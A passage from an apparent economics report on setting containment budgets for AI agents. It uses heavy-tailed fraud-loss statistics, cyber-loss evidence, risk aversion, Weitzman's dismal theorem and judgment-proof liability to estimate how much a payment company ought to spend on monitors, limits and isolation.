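Heavy tails also weaken the argument that a company can be risk-neutral because its losses average out. When the tail index is below 1, diversifying can increase the company's risk.

Suppose *n* companies each suffer one fraud, independently of the others, and agree to share the total cost equally. For any very large amount, the chance that each company's share exceeds it is about

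n^(1 − a)

times the chance that one company's own loss would have exceeded it. For a share to be that large, one of the companies must normally have suffered a loss *n* times as large. There are *n* companies that could suffer it, but it is *n*^*a* times less likely for each of them. With 100 companies and an index of 2, sharing cuts the chance of a very large bill to one hundredth. At 1.25 the chance falls only to about a third. At 0.9 it rises by 58 percent, and at 0.7 it is four times as high.

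Chen and Wang describe several proofs of this reversal. In 2005 Rustam Ibragimov showed that for stable distributions, another heavy-tailed family, spreading exposure across more risks makes large losses more likely when the mean is infinite. Chen, Paul Embrechts and Wang later proved a stronger result for independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less. In that case, a shared loss is at least as likely as an unshared one to exceed any given amount, large or small. Anyone who prefers smaller losses would therefore choose not to share them, whatever their attitude to risk.

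Both results assume that losses have no maximum. Real losses do have one, so a large enough pool eventually helps, but it may need far more members than anyone can find. By the same arithmetic, a single company can increase its risk of a very large loss by splitting work among agents. If ten independent agents each handle a tenth of the supplier payments, and each agent's losses follow the same distribution as a single agent's but at a tenth of the size, with a tail index of 0.9, a very large total loss is about 26 percent more likely than if one agent handled all the payments. The company gains from the split only if it also limits how much each agent can lose.

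### Fitting only the largest losses

Most of a company's incidents are routine, and a curve that fits them well may be badly wrong about disasters. Extreme value theory avoids this by using only the losses above a high threshold. It rests on a theorem that, for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

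P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ (xi) the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015) uses this distribution above the threshold and a more conventional one below it.

If the tail is close to a pure Pareto, the analyst can use the simpler Hill estimate, which divides the number of losses above the threshold by the sum of ln(loss/threshold) for those losses. Suppose five frauds have exceeded a threshold of $10 million and cost $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $200 million. The logarithms add up to 5.66, so the estimated tail index is 5/5.66, or 0.88. Without the $200 million fraud, the estimated index would be 1.50, and the company's estimated expected loss would be $2.4 million a year instead of infinite.

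More data would reduce the error, but it would take a very large sample. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. To estimate an index of 1.25 to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, an analyst needs about 600 such losses. Chen and Wang describe a common practice of using the largest 1 to 5 percent of a sample, so getting 600 losses above the threshold would require a sample of at least 12,000 frauds. Even with that much data, the best budget for the payment agent could be anywhere from $760,000 to $1.48 million.

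The choice of threshold can matter just as much. A low threshold lets ordinary losses distort the estimate, while a high one leaves few losses to estimate from. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) applied two standard threshold rules to the number of people affected by accidental data breaches. One rule kept 2,055 breaches and gave an index of 0.38, while the other kept 27 and gave 0.74. Chen and Wang warn that a popular graphical check on the fit also fails when the mean is infinite, because it uses averages.

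Finally, the method assumes that the curve continues in the same way beyond the largest loss on record. The company has to add facts that the loss data don't show, such as that the payment agent's bank account holds only $60 million, or that a new kind of attack could cost far more than any in the data.

### The evidence on cyber losses

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) gave the first prominent estimate of the tail index, based on the number of personal identities lost in each of 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. Losses above about 70,000 identities followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index stayed the same while the number of incidents rose sharply, and it was similar for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

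Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, described breach sizes differently, using data on 2,253 American breaches between 2005 and 2015. They tested more than 20 distributions on the full range of breach sizes, and only the log-normal passed. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Its extremes can be very large, but its mean and variance are always finite. The fit was poorer for breaches of more than a million records.

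The two studies disagree mainly about losses beyond the range of the data. Edwards and colleagues write that the earlier power law is indistinguishable from the tail of their own distribution. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) likewise found that a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum fitted the largest breaches equally well. The choice between them still matters for a budget. For the payment agent, a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.9 has an infinite mean, while a log-normal one with the same median and 99th percentile has a mean of about $50 million and gives a best budget of $2.15 million. In a record of 100 frauds, only about one would lie beyond the 99th percentile, so the company could not tell which distribution was right in that range.

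A decade of records can give little idea of how large a breach can be. The largest breach in the decade of data that Edwards and colleagues used exposed 130 million card numbers. By 2017 it was known that a 2013 breach at Yahoo had affected nearly 3 billion accounts, about 23 times as many.

The tail index for dollar losses depends on how cost grows with the number of records breached. Edwards and colleagues compare a flat cost of $201 per record with a formula in which total cost rises as the number of records to the power of 0.76. With a flat cost, the tail index is the same for dollars as for records. With the formula, an index of 0.7 for records becomes 0.92 for dollars, because very large breaches cost less per record. The uncertainty range for Maillart and Sornette's estimate then runs from about 0.8 to just above 1. Cost data are therefore better evidence for a budget than record counts,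 although there are far fewer of them.

Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, took cyber incidents from a database of companies' operational losses and used a threshold to separate the "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. Chen and Wang report a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 from this work and a related study. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used monetary losses between 2008 and 2020 and also estimated indices below 1. It concluded that losses in every business sector were largely of the infinite-mean type.

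Eling, Ibragimov and Ning used two commercial databases of monetary losses, Advisen and SAS, and reported how uncertain their estimates were. These are the results with the threshold rule they mainly relied on:

| Type of incident and database | Losses above the threshold | Tail index | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, Advisen | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Accidental, Advisen | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
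| Malicious, SAS | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| Accidental, SAS | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that the mean is infinite in most cases. Their results for records strongly support this, but three of the four intervals for monetary losses include 1, so the mean monetary loss could well be finite. For the payment agent, the first interval alone gives budgets from $1.2 million to $13.6 million if losses can reach $1 trillion, and from $670,000 to $1.4 million if losses cannot exceed $100 million.

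*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), a study of cyber complaints to the French police, found a somewhat lighter tail. In the terms used here, its index was 1.24 for all complaints and 1.23 for fraud, which made up 87 percent of them. At these values the expected loss is finite, and the best budget for the payment agent is close to the original $1 million. Differences between the samples probably explain part of the disagreement. SAS includes only losses above $100,000, and Advisen has cost figures for only about 5 to 10 percent of its incidents, whereas police complaints can include small losses that never reach the news. Eling and colleagues compared the periods before and after American states required companies to disclose breaches, and found no strong evidence that large incidents were overrepresented.

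Ramjee and Leverett (2025), in *From ransoms to ruin*, found that ransom payments had different distributions for different strains of ransomware. They cite earlier work suggesting that such a mixture can look like a power law even if its parts do not. A single tail index for "cyber losses" may therefore not describe any particular threat well, and the estimate can change just because attackers switch strains.

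The heavy tail of losses across an industry may not describe a particular company's risk. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses increased with the size of the organization. An organization with ten times as many employees could lose about 20 times as many identities. They infer that much of the heavy tail comes from combining small organizations with very large ones. Within a single organization, small and large losses were about equally likely once an attacker got in. A mid-sized company that uses the industry's tail could therefore overestimate its worst case and underestimate how often a breach will come close to its actual worst case.

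### Loss records for AI agents

There is not yet a set of AI agent losses from which to estimate a tail index. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the available public data on advanced AI systems in general. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years. The paper cautions that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

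The same report finds "signs of thickening tails." In 2022, a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some wrongful death lawsuits could also settle for millions or tens of millions. If the average loss rises fivefold while the frequency falls by 80 percent, the expected loss stays the same, so the falling incident rate does not by itself justify a smaller budget.

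A rising record loss does not prove that the tail has become heavier, though. The largest of *n* Pareto losses typically grows in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*), where *a* is the tail index, even if the distribution stays the same. If *a* is 1.25 and the number of incidents quadruples, the largest loss roughly triples. The increase from a disputed refund to tens of millions is much larger, but these are selected cases, some of the amounts are only claims, and chatbots and search features are not agents.

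Waiting for better records may not solve the problem. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it increases 64-fold in two years. Records gathered over those two years would combine losses from very different systems, and the oldest would be of little use in predicting losses from the agent a company is about to deploy.

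### Borrowed distributions

A company without its own data can borrow a distribution from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes two ways to do this. In the first, the analyst starts with the known distribution for an older technology and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure with heavy-tailed losses. Experts choose ε and the weight of the tail, and the analyst revises both as data arrive. In the second, the analyst assumes that the AI system behaves just like the process it replaces, then re-estimates the distribution and tests whether its form still fits.

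For the payment agent, the older distribution could be the experts' earlier range for the cost of a fraud, which has an average of $12.7 million and gives a best budget of $590,000. Suppose the company adds a 1 percent chance that the cost of a fraud instead comes from a Pareto tail that starts at $44 million and has an index of 1.25. The best budget rises to about $720,000, or to $1.15 million if the chance is 5 percent. The company might need a record of 100 frauds to tell these two cases apart, since it would expect one extreme fraud in the first case and five in the second. Collecting that record would take 500 years at the company's current rate of fraud.

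The method makes the guess about extreme failures explicit, so others can challenge it, and it is better than assuming that such failures never happen. But goodness-of-fit tests offer little protection against a bad guess. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Perrier suggests as one option, is most sensitive to the middle of a distribution, so a model that fits well there can pass even if its tail is entirely wrong.

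Choosing the lookalike is also difficult. Fraud seems the natural comparison for a payment agent. The French complaints give an index of 1.23, but Chen and Wang cite another study, of frauds detected inside firms, with an index of 0.65. If losses can reach $1 trillion, an index of 1.23 implies a budget of about $1 million, and 0.65 implies about $12 million. With a maximum loss of $100 million, the budgets are about $600,000 and $1.4 million. Other candidates in Chen and Wang's survey are operational losses at banks, with indices from 0.7 to 1.2, and nuclear accidents, with 0.6 to 0.7. With this much choice, an analyst could probably find a credible distribution to support a budget they already wanted.

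A loss distribution borrowed from other organizations also reflects their security controls. Chong, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management*, note that detailed data are lacking on how security spending changes the frequency and size of losses. There is some evidence that the tail of a distribution can change. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) examined 60,767 incidents at one large organization over more than six years and found that the effort needed to resolve them followed a power law that became less skewed over time. The study measured staff effort instead of money and covered only one organization.

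All the budgets above assume that spending prevents small and large frauds in equal proportion. With an index of 1.25, a monitor that halves every kind of fraud removes half of the expected loss. If it halves the ordinary frauds but misses the worst 1 percent, it removes only 30 percent, even though the company's incident count is almost the same in both cases.

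## Losses that could end the company or cannot be undone

With a tail index of 1.25 and a budget of $1 million, the payment company still has a 10 percent chance of a fraud each year, and about one fraud in 56 costs more than $100 million. The probability of a loss that large is therefore about 0.18 percent a year, or 1.8 percent over ten years. If the company has $100 million in capital, such a loss ends it. The risk-neutral calculation already includes these frauds at their full dollar cost, but it leaves out the later years of business the company loses.

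### Bets that a company can lose only once

Suppose a company can stake all its capital each year on a bet with a 98 percent chance of a 10 percent gain and a 2 percent chance of losing everything. The average gain is 7.8 percent, so a risk-neutral company takes the bet every year. If many companies did this for 50 years, their average capital would grow 43-fold. But 64 percent would have gone bankrupt, and the average would come entirely from the other 36 percent, whose capital would have grown 117-fold. An investor who owned a small share of every company would do very well if the companies failed independently, but someone who relied on a single company for their livelihood would probably lose it.

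A risk-neutral company can account for part of this by adding the value of its future business to any loss that would end it. Suppose the payment company's future profits are worth $400 million today. Since 1.8 percent of frauds exceed $100 million, this adds about $7.2 million to the average cost of a fraud and raises the best budget from $1 million to $1.33 million. The average still includes amounts that a bankrupt company could never pay. An owner who would pay more than this to avoid the same chance of ruin is risk-averse.

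### Why a risk-averse company may spend less

Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function, which converts an amount of money, *c*, into how much it matters to the person who has it. The most common one is

U(c) = c^(1 − η)/(1 − η)

or the logarithm of *c* when η (eta) is 1. An extra dollar is worth *c*^(−η), so with η at 2, a company that loses half its money values the next dollar four times as much. The company then chooses the budget with the highest average utility instead of the highest average wealth. If η is 1 or more, it refuses the yearly bet described above however large the gain, because the utility of having nothing is minus infinity.

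*An economic analysis of the optimal information security investment* (Huang, Hu and Behara, 2008) studies a risk-averse firm. Whether such a firm should spend more on security than a risk-neutral one depends on what the money buys. Suppose the payment company has $25 million in capital and faces at most one fraud a year, which would cost $20 million. The first $1 million spent on a monitor halves the probability of a fraud, while the first $1 million spent on tighter payment limits halves the loss. The table shows the best budget for each option if the company can buy only one.

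| Risk aversion (η) | Monitor | Payment limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| 1 | $1.48m | $1.37m |
| 2 | $1.42m | $1.66m |
| 3 | $0.91m | $1.90m |
| 4 | $0.48m | $2.11m |

A company that spends $1 million on the monitor and suffers a fraud anyway has $4 million left instead of $5 million. With η at 4, a dollar is then worth about 1,300 times as much as in a year without a fraud, when the company has $24 million. A very risk-averse company therefore prefers to keep some of the money in case the monitor fails. Payment limits don't have this drawback, because the company gets the benefit in the year when it needs money most.

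In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the terms "self-protection" for spending that reduces the probability of a loss and "self-insurance" for spending that reduces its size. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984), Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed that greater risk aversion increases spending on self-insurance but not necessarily on self-protection.

This does not mean a cautious company should cut back on preventing rare disasters. Hofmann, in *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, finds that a more risk-averse person who can also save chooses more self-protection if and only if the probability of the loss is small enough. Suppose a company with $1.25 billion faces a 0.4 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is $4 million, as before, and the loss again takes 80 percent of the company's capital. If the first million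 dollars still halves the probability, the risk-neutral budget stays at $1 million, but the best budget rises to $3.4 million with η at 2 and $12.8 million with η at 4. It rises because the company will almost certainly pay for this protection in a year without a disaster, when it can spare the money.

The $12.8 million is more than three times the expected loss. A risk-averse company can therefore have good reason to exceed both the 37 percent ceiling and the looser limit of the whole expected loss. But risk aversion hardly matters if a loss is small compared with the company's capital. With $500 million in capital and η at 2, the payment company's best budget for the monitor is $1.03 million.

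It is hard to say what η should be for a company. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives a range of 1.5 to 4 from research in macroeconomics and finance, and across that range the monitor's budget in the table falls by about two-thirds. The people who set security budgets seem to be risk-averse. *Are information security professionals expected value maximizers?* reports an online experiment in which professionals stated how much they would pay to avoid gambles that could only lose money. They did not minimize expected losses, and they disliked both risk and unknown probabilities. But their answers also changed with how the researchers framed the choices, so a company could not rely on a questionnaire alone to find its η.

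### Which containment measures do which

| Measure | What it mainly reduces | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Input filters and attack testing | Probability | |
| Human approval | Probability | Reduces size if only large actions need it |
| Monitoring | Probability, if it blocks the action | Reduces size if the alarm comes afterwards |
| Narrow permissions and payment limits | Size | Removing a permission entirely can make a loss impossible |
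| Isolation | Size | Can also keep attackers away from the agent |
| Shutdown | Size | Helps only if the loss builds up over time |
| Recovery | Size | Helps only if someone can repair the damage |

If a single fraud could nearly bankrupt a company, the results above support narrow permissions, payment limits and isolation over another filter. These are mostly part of what Choi calls architecture, which changes slowly, so the company has to start on them before giving the agent much authority.

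The advantage is smaller if the limits might fail. *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (Courbage, 2017) mentions earlier work on unreliable prevention, where the possible failure of a measure adds another risk. If a software fault lets the agent ignore its payment limit, the company bears the whole $20 million loss on top of what it spent on the limit, which is the same drawback the monitor has.

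When a loss cannot be undone, the only measures that help are those that work before it happens or limit in advance how much can be lost. Restoring a backup does not make a leaked secret confidential again, and shutting down an agent does not recover model weights that a thief has already copied.

Losses that cannot be undone also weaken the reason for spending less on prevention. The economists Cook and Graham point out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers things that have an appropriate market value, and that there was no similar theory for irreplaceable ones. If an agent leaks a company's secret designs, the company may still have plenty of cash, but cash cannot make the designs secret again. An extra dollar is then worth little more than before the leak, so a risk-averse company gains little by saving the money rather than spending it on prevention.

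### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The company in the table could lose at most $20 million. When the largest possible loss is unknown, the same kind of utility function can lead to an absurd budget. Weitzman proved such a result, which he called the "dismal theorem," in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His example is climate change, but the mathematics applies to any risk that meets three conditions.

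**Nobody knows how thick the tail is.** Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's spread, they could treat extreme falls as vanishingly rare. But they have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has much thicker tails. With ten degrees of freedom, or roughly ten observations, the chance of a fall of six standard deviations is about one in 15,000 instead of one in a billion. More observations make the tail thinner, but with any finite number, the probability of a fall still shrinks only as a power of its size.

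Weitzman assumes that people stay equally averse to risking a given share of their consumption, however poor they become. Under this assumption, the value of one more unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

**Nothing limits the loss.** Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

If *y* is the logarithm of future consumption and *f*(*y*) its probability density, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption is proportional to

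∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

As *y* falls, the first factor grows exponentially, while *f*(*y*) shrinks only as a power of *y*. Their product therefore grows as outcomes get worse, and the integral is infinite, so people should be willing to give up almost everything today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future. For the payment agent, the average loss was infinite only when the tail index was 1 or less. Here the integral is infinite for any tail index because the heavy tail applies to the logarithm of consumption.

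Weitzman does not recommend spending everything. He prevents the infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and he derives that level from the value they place on survival. If survival is worth *m* times a year's consumption and the chance of extinction is *q*, then with η at 2 the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger is

mq/(1 + mq)

With a 0.5 percent chance of extinction and *m* at 1,000, this is 83 percent, the figure in Weitzman's example. It is 33 percent with *m* at 100, which he considers a rough estimate for one person's life, and 98 percent with *m* at 10,000. The answer is now finite, but it depends mostly on *m*, which nobody knows how to measure.

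### What the critics accept and reject

The economist William Nordhaus objects mainly to the idea that an extra dollar can have unlimited value. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's utility function with η above 1 implies that the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

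Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail does not by itself make expected utility infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to *c*^*k*, so that a lower *k* means a heavier tail. Expected utility is then finite whenever η is less than *k* + 2. For example, it is finite when η is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but infinite when η is 3.5 and *k* is 1. Weitzman's result differs because he applies the heavy tail to the logarithm of consumption, not to consumption itself. An analyst with no evidence for either assumption can therefore get a finite or an infinite answer by choosing between them.

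Pindyck shows that a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one if the value of an extra dollar has a limit. He compares two distributions of global warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. With η at 2 and no limit, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times its value today under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the heavy-tailed one. If that value stops rising at 5°C of warming, Pindyck's formulas give about 10.4 for the thin tail and 7.9 for the heavy one. The thin-tailed distribution makes moderately bad outcomes more likely (a 22 percent chance of at least 3°C, compared with 16 percent), and with the limit these matter more than the extremes. A heavy tail in a company's loss data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its budget has to rise.

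Weitzman anticipated the proposal to set a limit and argued that it only replaces infinity with a very large number whose size depends on where the analyst puts the limit. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, tests this with a smooth utility function. In one heavy-tailed example, changing one parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, as Weitzman would expect, but above 1 the parameter makes little difference. Millner concludes that the infinite result comes from economists using a convenient formula outside its proper range, but that replacing the formula doesn't settle the ethical question of how bad a catastrophe is.

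Another objection is that the theorem includes no policy. It puts an infinite value on the first certain unit of future consumption, but Millner shows that the best amount to set aside can still be far less than everything people have. This result holds only if people can save for the future with certainty. If spending only makes a disaster less likely, Millner finds that the infinite value can return and apply to the whole budget. Nordhaus adds that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice of policy.

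The objection about policy is the most useful one for setting a containment budget. If a monitor catches ordinary frauds but would miss a billion-dollar one, the possibility of such a fraud may be a strong reason to reduce what the agent can access, but it is no reason to buy a better monitor of the same kind.

By 2011 Weitzman and Nordhaus were closer in their views than the name "dismal theorem" suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its mathematics. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis and agreed that extreme events need careful study.

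### A company's ruin and a society's

Companies are at least as uncertain about the tail as societies are. Even a company with ten years of records on one AI agent has only about as much information as the ten observations above provide.

The other two conditions mostly fail for a company. A payment company worth $500 million can lose its owners at most $500 million. Weitzman makes an exception for risks that affect only one small part of a person's or a society's wealth, and a diversified shareholder's stake in one company fits that description. Such a shareholder has little reason to want the company to be more than slightly risk-averse. A founder with everything invested in the company has much more reason, as do employees who could not easily find other work. The choice of η therefore depends partly on whose interests the budget is meant to serve.

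Diversification also requires that the companies don't all fail together. Millner makes this point about a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, which supports evaluating public projects in a risk-neutral way but assumes their risks are uncorrelated. If thousands of companies run agents on the same model and one flaw ruins many of them, diversification no longer protects shareholders who own a little of each.

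For a society, all three conditions are at least plausible. It has no outside investor to absorb its losses, and no market price limits the value of its survival. Some of the risks that Amodei names, such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model, could in principle affect everyone. Asking individuals what they would pay may not establish a limit either. Millner shows that even if every person's utility has a limit, the total for society may have none, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate it. This result assumes that everyone's utility can be added up and that there is no upper limit to how risk-averse a person can be, and one can reasonably reject both assumptions.

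A society must also divide its money among several dangers. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10 percent of national income if it were the only one. Together they would take 120 percent, so the society has to spend less on each. A developer that faces weapons misuse, theft of its weights and loss of control has the same problem if it sets a separate budget for each.

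The best budget for the payment agent depends on how much would be lost in a fraud above $100 million. With $400 million of future profits at stake, the best budget was $1.33 million. If the same event would instead cause public harm worth $4 billion, the best budget for society would be about $3.3 million, rising to about $11 million for harm worth $40 billion. All three figures are still risk-neutral and use the same probabilities. The company can estimate its future profits from its accounts, but it has no comparable source for the value of the public harm.

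## Losses that fall on other people

If a fraud costs $500 million and the payment company has only $100 million, its owners lose $100 million, and suppliers, customers and lenders bear the rest. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it owes more in damages than it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects spending on safety. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability.

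### When the company's assets run out

Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the assets of the person or company that might cause it. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. The injurer instead minimizes

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

as Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes it. If *y* is below *h*, each dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves everyone together, so the injurer takes too little care. With very low assets, it may take none.

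Suppose frauds against the payment agent again cost at least $4 million, with a tail index of 1.25 and an average of $20 million. A company with assets *A* (in millions of dollars) bears an average of

4 + 16 × [1 − (4/A)^0.25]

million dollars per fraud. The company's best budget follows from this smaller average.

| Company's assets | Average loss per fraud it bears | Average loss others bear | Company's best budget |
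|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $4.9m | $15.1m | $0 |
| $20m | $9.3m | $10.7m | $0.36m |
| $100m | $12.8m | $7.2m | $0.60m |
| $500m | $15.2m | $4.8m | $0.74m |
| $5bn | $17.3m | $2.7m | $0.86m |
| Unlimited | $20m | $0 | $1.00m |

In this example, the company has $100 million of assets and spends $600,000 when $1 million would be best for everyone together. The shortfall raises the total of spending and expected losses by only about $100,000 a year, because that total changes slowly near the best budget. With a tail index of 1.1, the increase is about $880,000.

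Being judgment-proof can distort a company's choice of containment measures more than the size of its budget. With no other containment spending in place, a hard limit that capped every fraud at $100 million would save other people $1.4 million a year and save the company nothing. Such a company therefore has little reason to buy containment that works only on the worst cases.

The cap on what the company can lose also keeps its average loss finite. With a tail index of 0.9, the average loss from a fraud is infinite, but a company with $100 million bears only $19.2 million of it on average. Its best budget is $960,000, almost the same as in the original example with a fixed $20 million loss. The simulations converge and the budget looks reasonable, but only because other people bear the losses above $100 million. If frauds could reach $1 trillion, the best budget for society would be $3.5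 million.

The severity of the problem depends on everything the owners stand to lose, including future profits. If a fraud above $100 million also destroys $400 million of future profits, the average cost to the owners rises from $12.8 million to $20 million (at an index of 1.25) and the best budget returns to $1 million. The match is exact only because the assumed $400 million happens to equal the average amount by which such frauds exceed $100 million. An established company with good prospects has a much stronger reason to be careful than a start-up with the same cash and poor prospects.

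Shavell also shows that judgment-proof companies take on too many risky activities. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can lose only its own $100 million. The payment agent costs its owner about $2.2 million a year, counting the owner's budget and its share of the expected losses, but it costs society $3.1 million. If the agent saves $2.5 million a year in wages, the owner will use it, although society loses about $600,000 a year.

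### Harm the company could pay for but doesn't

Even a rich company can leave other people to bear losses it causes, if the victims can't trace the harm or the law doesn't make the company pay. Economists call these losses externalities. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, give the example of a firm that passes a computer virus to its business partners. If the partners could easily trace the virus and hold the firm liable, the firm would bear their costs.

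The same report, written for the US Department of Homeland Security, extends the Gordon-Loeb model to externalities. The loss in the formula becomes the private loss plus the external loss, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. If every $20 million fraud also causes $20 million of harm that the payment company never pays for, the expected loss to society is $8 million a year and the best budget is √8 − 1, or $1.83 million. The 37 percent ceiling doubles from $1.47 million to $2.94 million.

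The ceiling applies to the total budget, not to each increase in it. Suppose a company's own expected loss is $1 million, and on this curve its best budget is zero. Adding $500,000 of expected harm to others raises the best budget for society from zero to about $225,000, or 45 percent of the added harm.

Executives interviewed by Gordon and colleagues gave externalities little if any weight when they set security budgets. Four case studies, including Target and JPMorgan Chase, suggest that firms could do this because major breaches, though they often hurt a year's earnings, usually had no significant long-term effect on the company's finances. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) accordingly describes the resulting underinvestment as potentially rational for each firm.

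Protection can also harm others by diverting attacks to them, a case that *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* adds to the model. If a better invoice filter only sends the thief to a competitor's payment agent, the company gains but society doesn't, so the company's budget could be higher than is best for society. Diversion seems likely when thieves choose among many similar targets, but it hardly applies to an agent that escapes its own limits.

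### What changes when the company also chooses how much to deploy

Choi adds externalities to the model in which a company chooses both deployment and defense. If others suffer *e* dollars of harm for every dollar the company loses, a planner who controls both choices solves the same problem as the company, but with the severity of a breach, λ, multiplied by 1 + *e*. A regulator who controls only deployment has to take into account that the company still chooses its defense in its own interest.

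Take the company that upgraded its AI to capability 4 but kept the agent's authority at 1. It chose 6 units of deployment and 6 of defense. If *e* is 1.25, Choi's formulas give these results:

| Who chooses | Deployment | Defense | Breach probability | Company's profit | Harm to others | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 6 | 6 | 50% | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| A regulator, deployment only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
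| A planner, both | 4 | 8 | 33% | 14.7 | 6.7 | 8 |

When the regulator limits deployment to 3.5 units, the company cuts its defense in the same proportion, so each remaining unit is as poorly protected as before. The planner allows slightly more deployment and demands more than twice the defense. For AI agents, this favors containment rules over limits on how many agents a company may run, provided someone can check the containment.

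In Choi's own illustration, authority grows with capability, so the results are harsher. With *e* set at 1.5 for healthcare, a regulator who controls only deployment would allow none, while a healthcare company would choose 1 unit. For retail, with *e* at 0.3, deployment falls only from 2.62 to 2.26. Choi picked these values of *e* to illustrate the model, so the results are not evidence that hospitals should avoid AI.

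### Liability, mandatory cover and regulation

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, but a judgment-proof company considers those losses only up to the value of its assets. Shavell finds that a negligence rule works better, because a company that takes the care the court requires owes nothing and so has a strong incentive to meet that standard. Suppose all the losses from the payment agent fall on suppliers, who can sue, and the court requires $1 million of protection. A company with $100 million can spend the $1 million and owe nothing, or spend less and face a total cost of at least $2.2 million. In this example, even a company with a little over $5 million would choose to comply.

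Shavell's ranking isn't settled, because his model treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the money available for damages. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds more care under strict liability when care costs money, as containment does. In the payment example, negligence still does better, so the ranking seems to depend on the details. A larger difficulty is that a court applying a negligence rule has to know how much containment is adequate, and the companies themselves don't know. A company that meets the standard also pays nothing toward the remaining $2 million a year of expected harm, so it may still use the agent too much.

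Extending liability to a richer party, such as a parent company, can help if that party can control the risk. The case for making a model's developer pay for a deployer's losses is mixed, because the developer can fix a flaw in the model but doesn't decide whether a retailer lets the agent move money.

Lawmakers can also require a company to hold enough assets or insurance before it uses a dangerous technology. A strict asset requirement shuts out companies that could do the work responsibly. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are about $100,000. An owner willing to pay that $100,000 may not have $2 million in assets. Mandatory insurance shuts out fewer companies because they pay a premium instead, but if the insurer can't observe how careful the owner is, coverage weakens the owner's reason to be careful.

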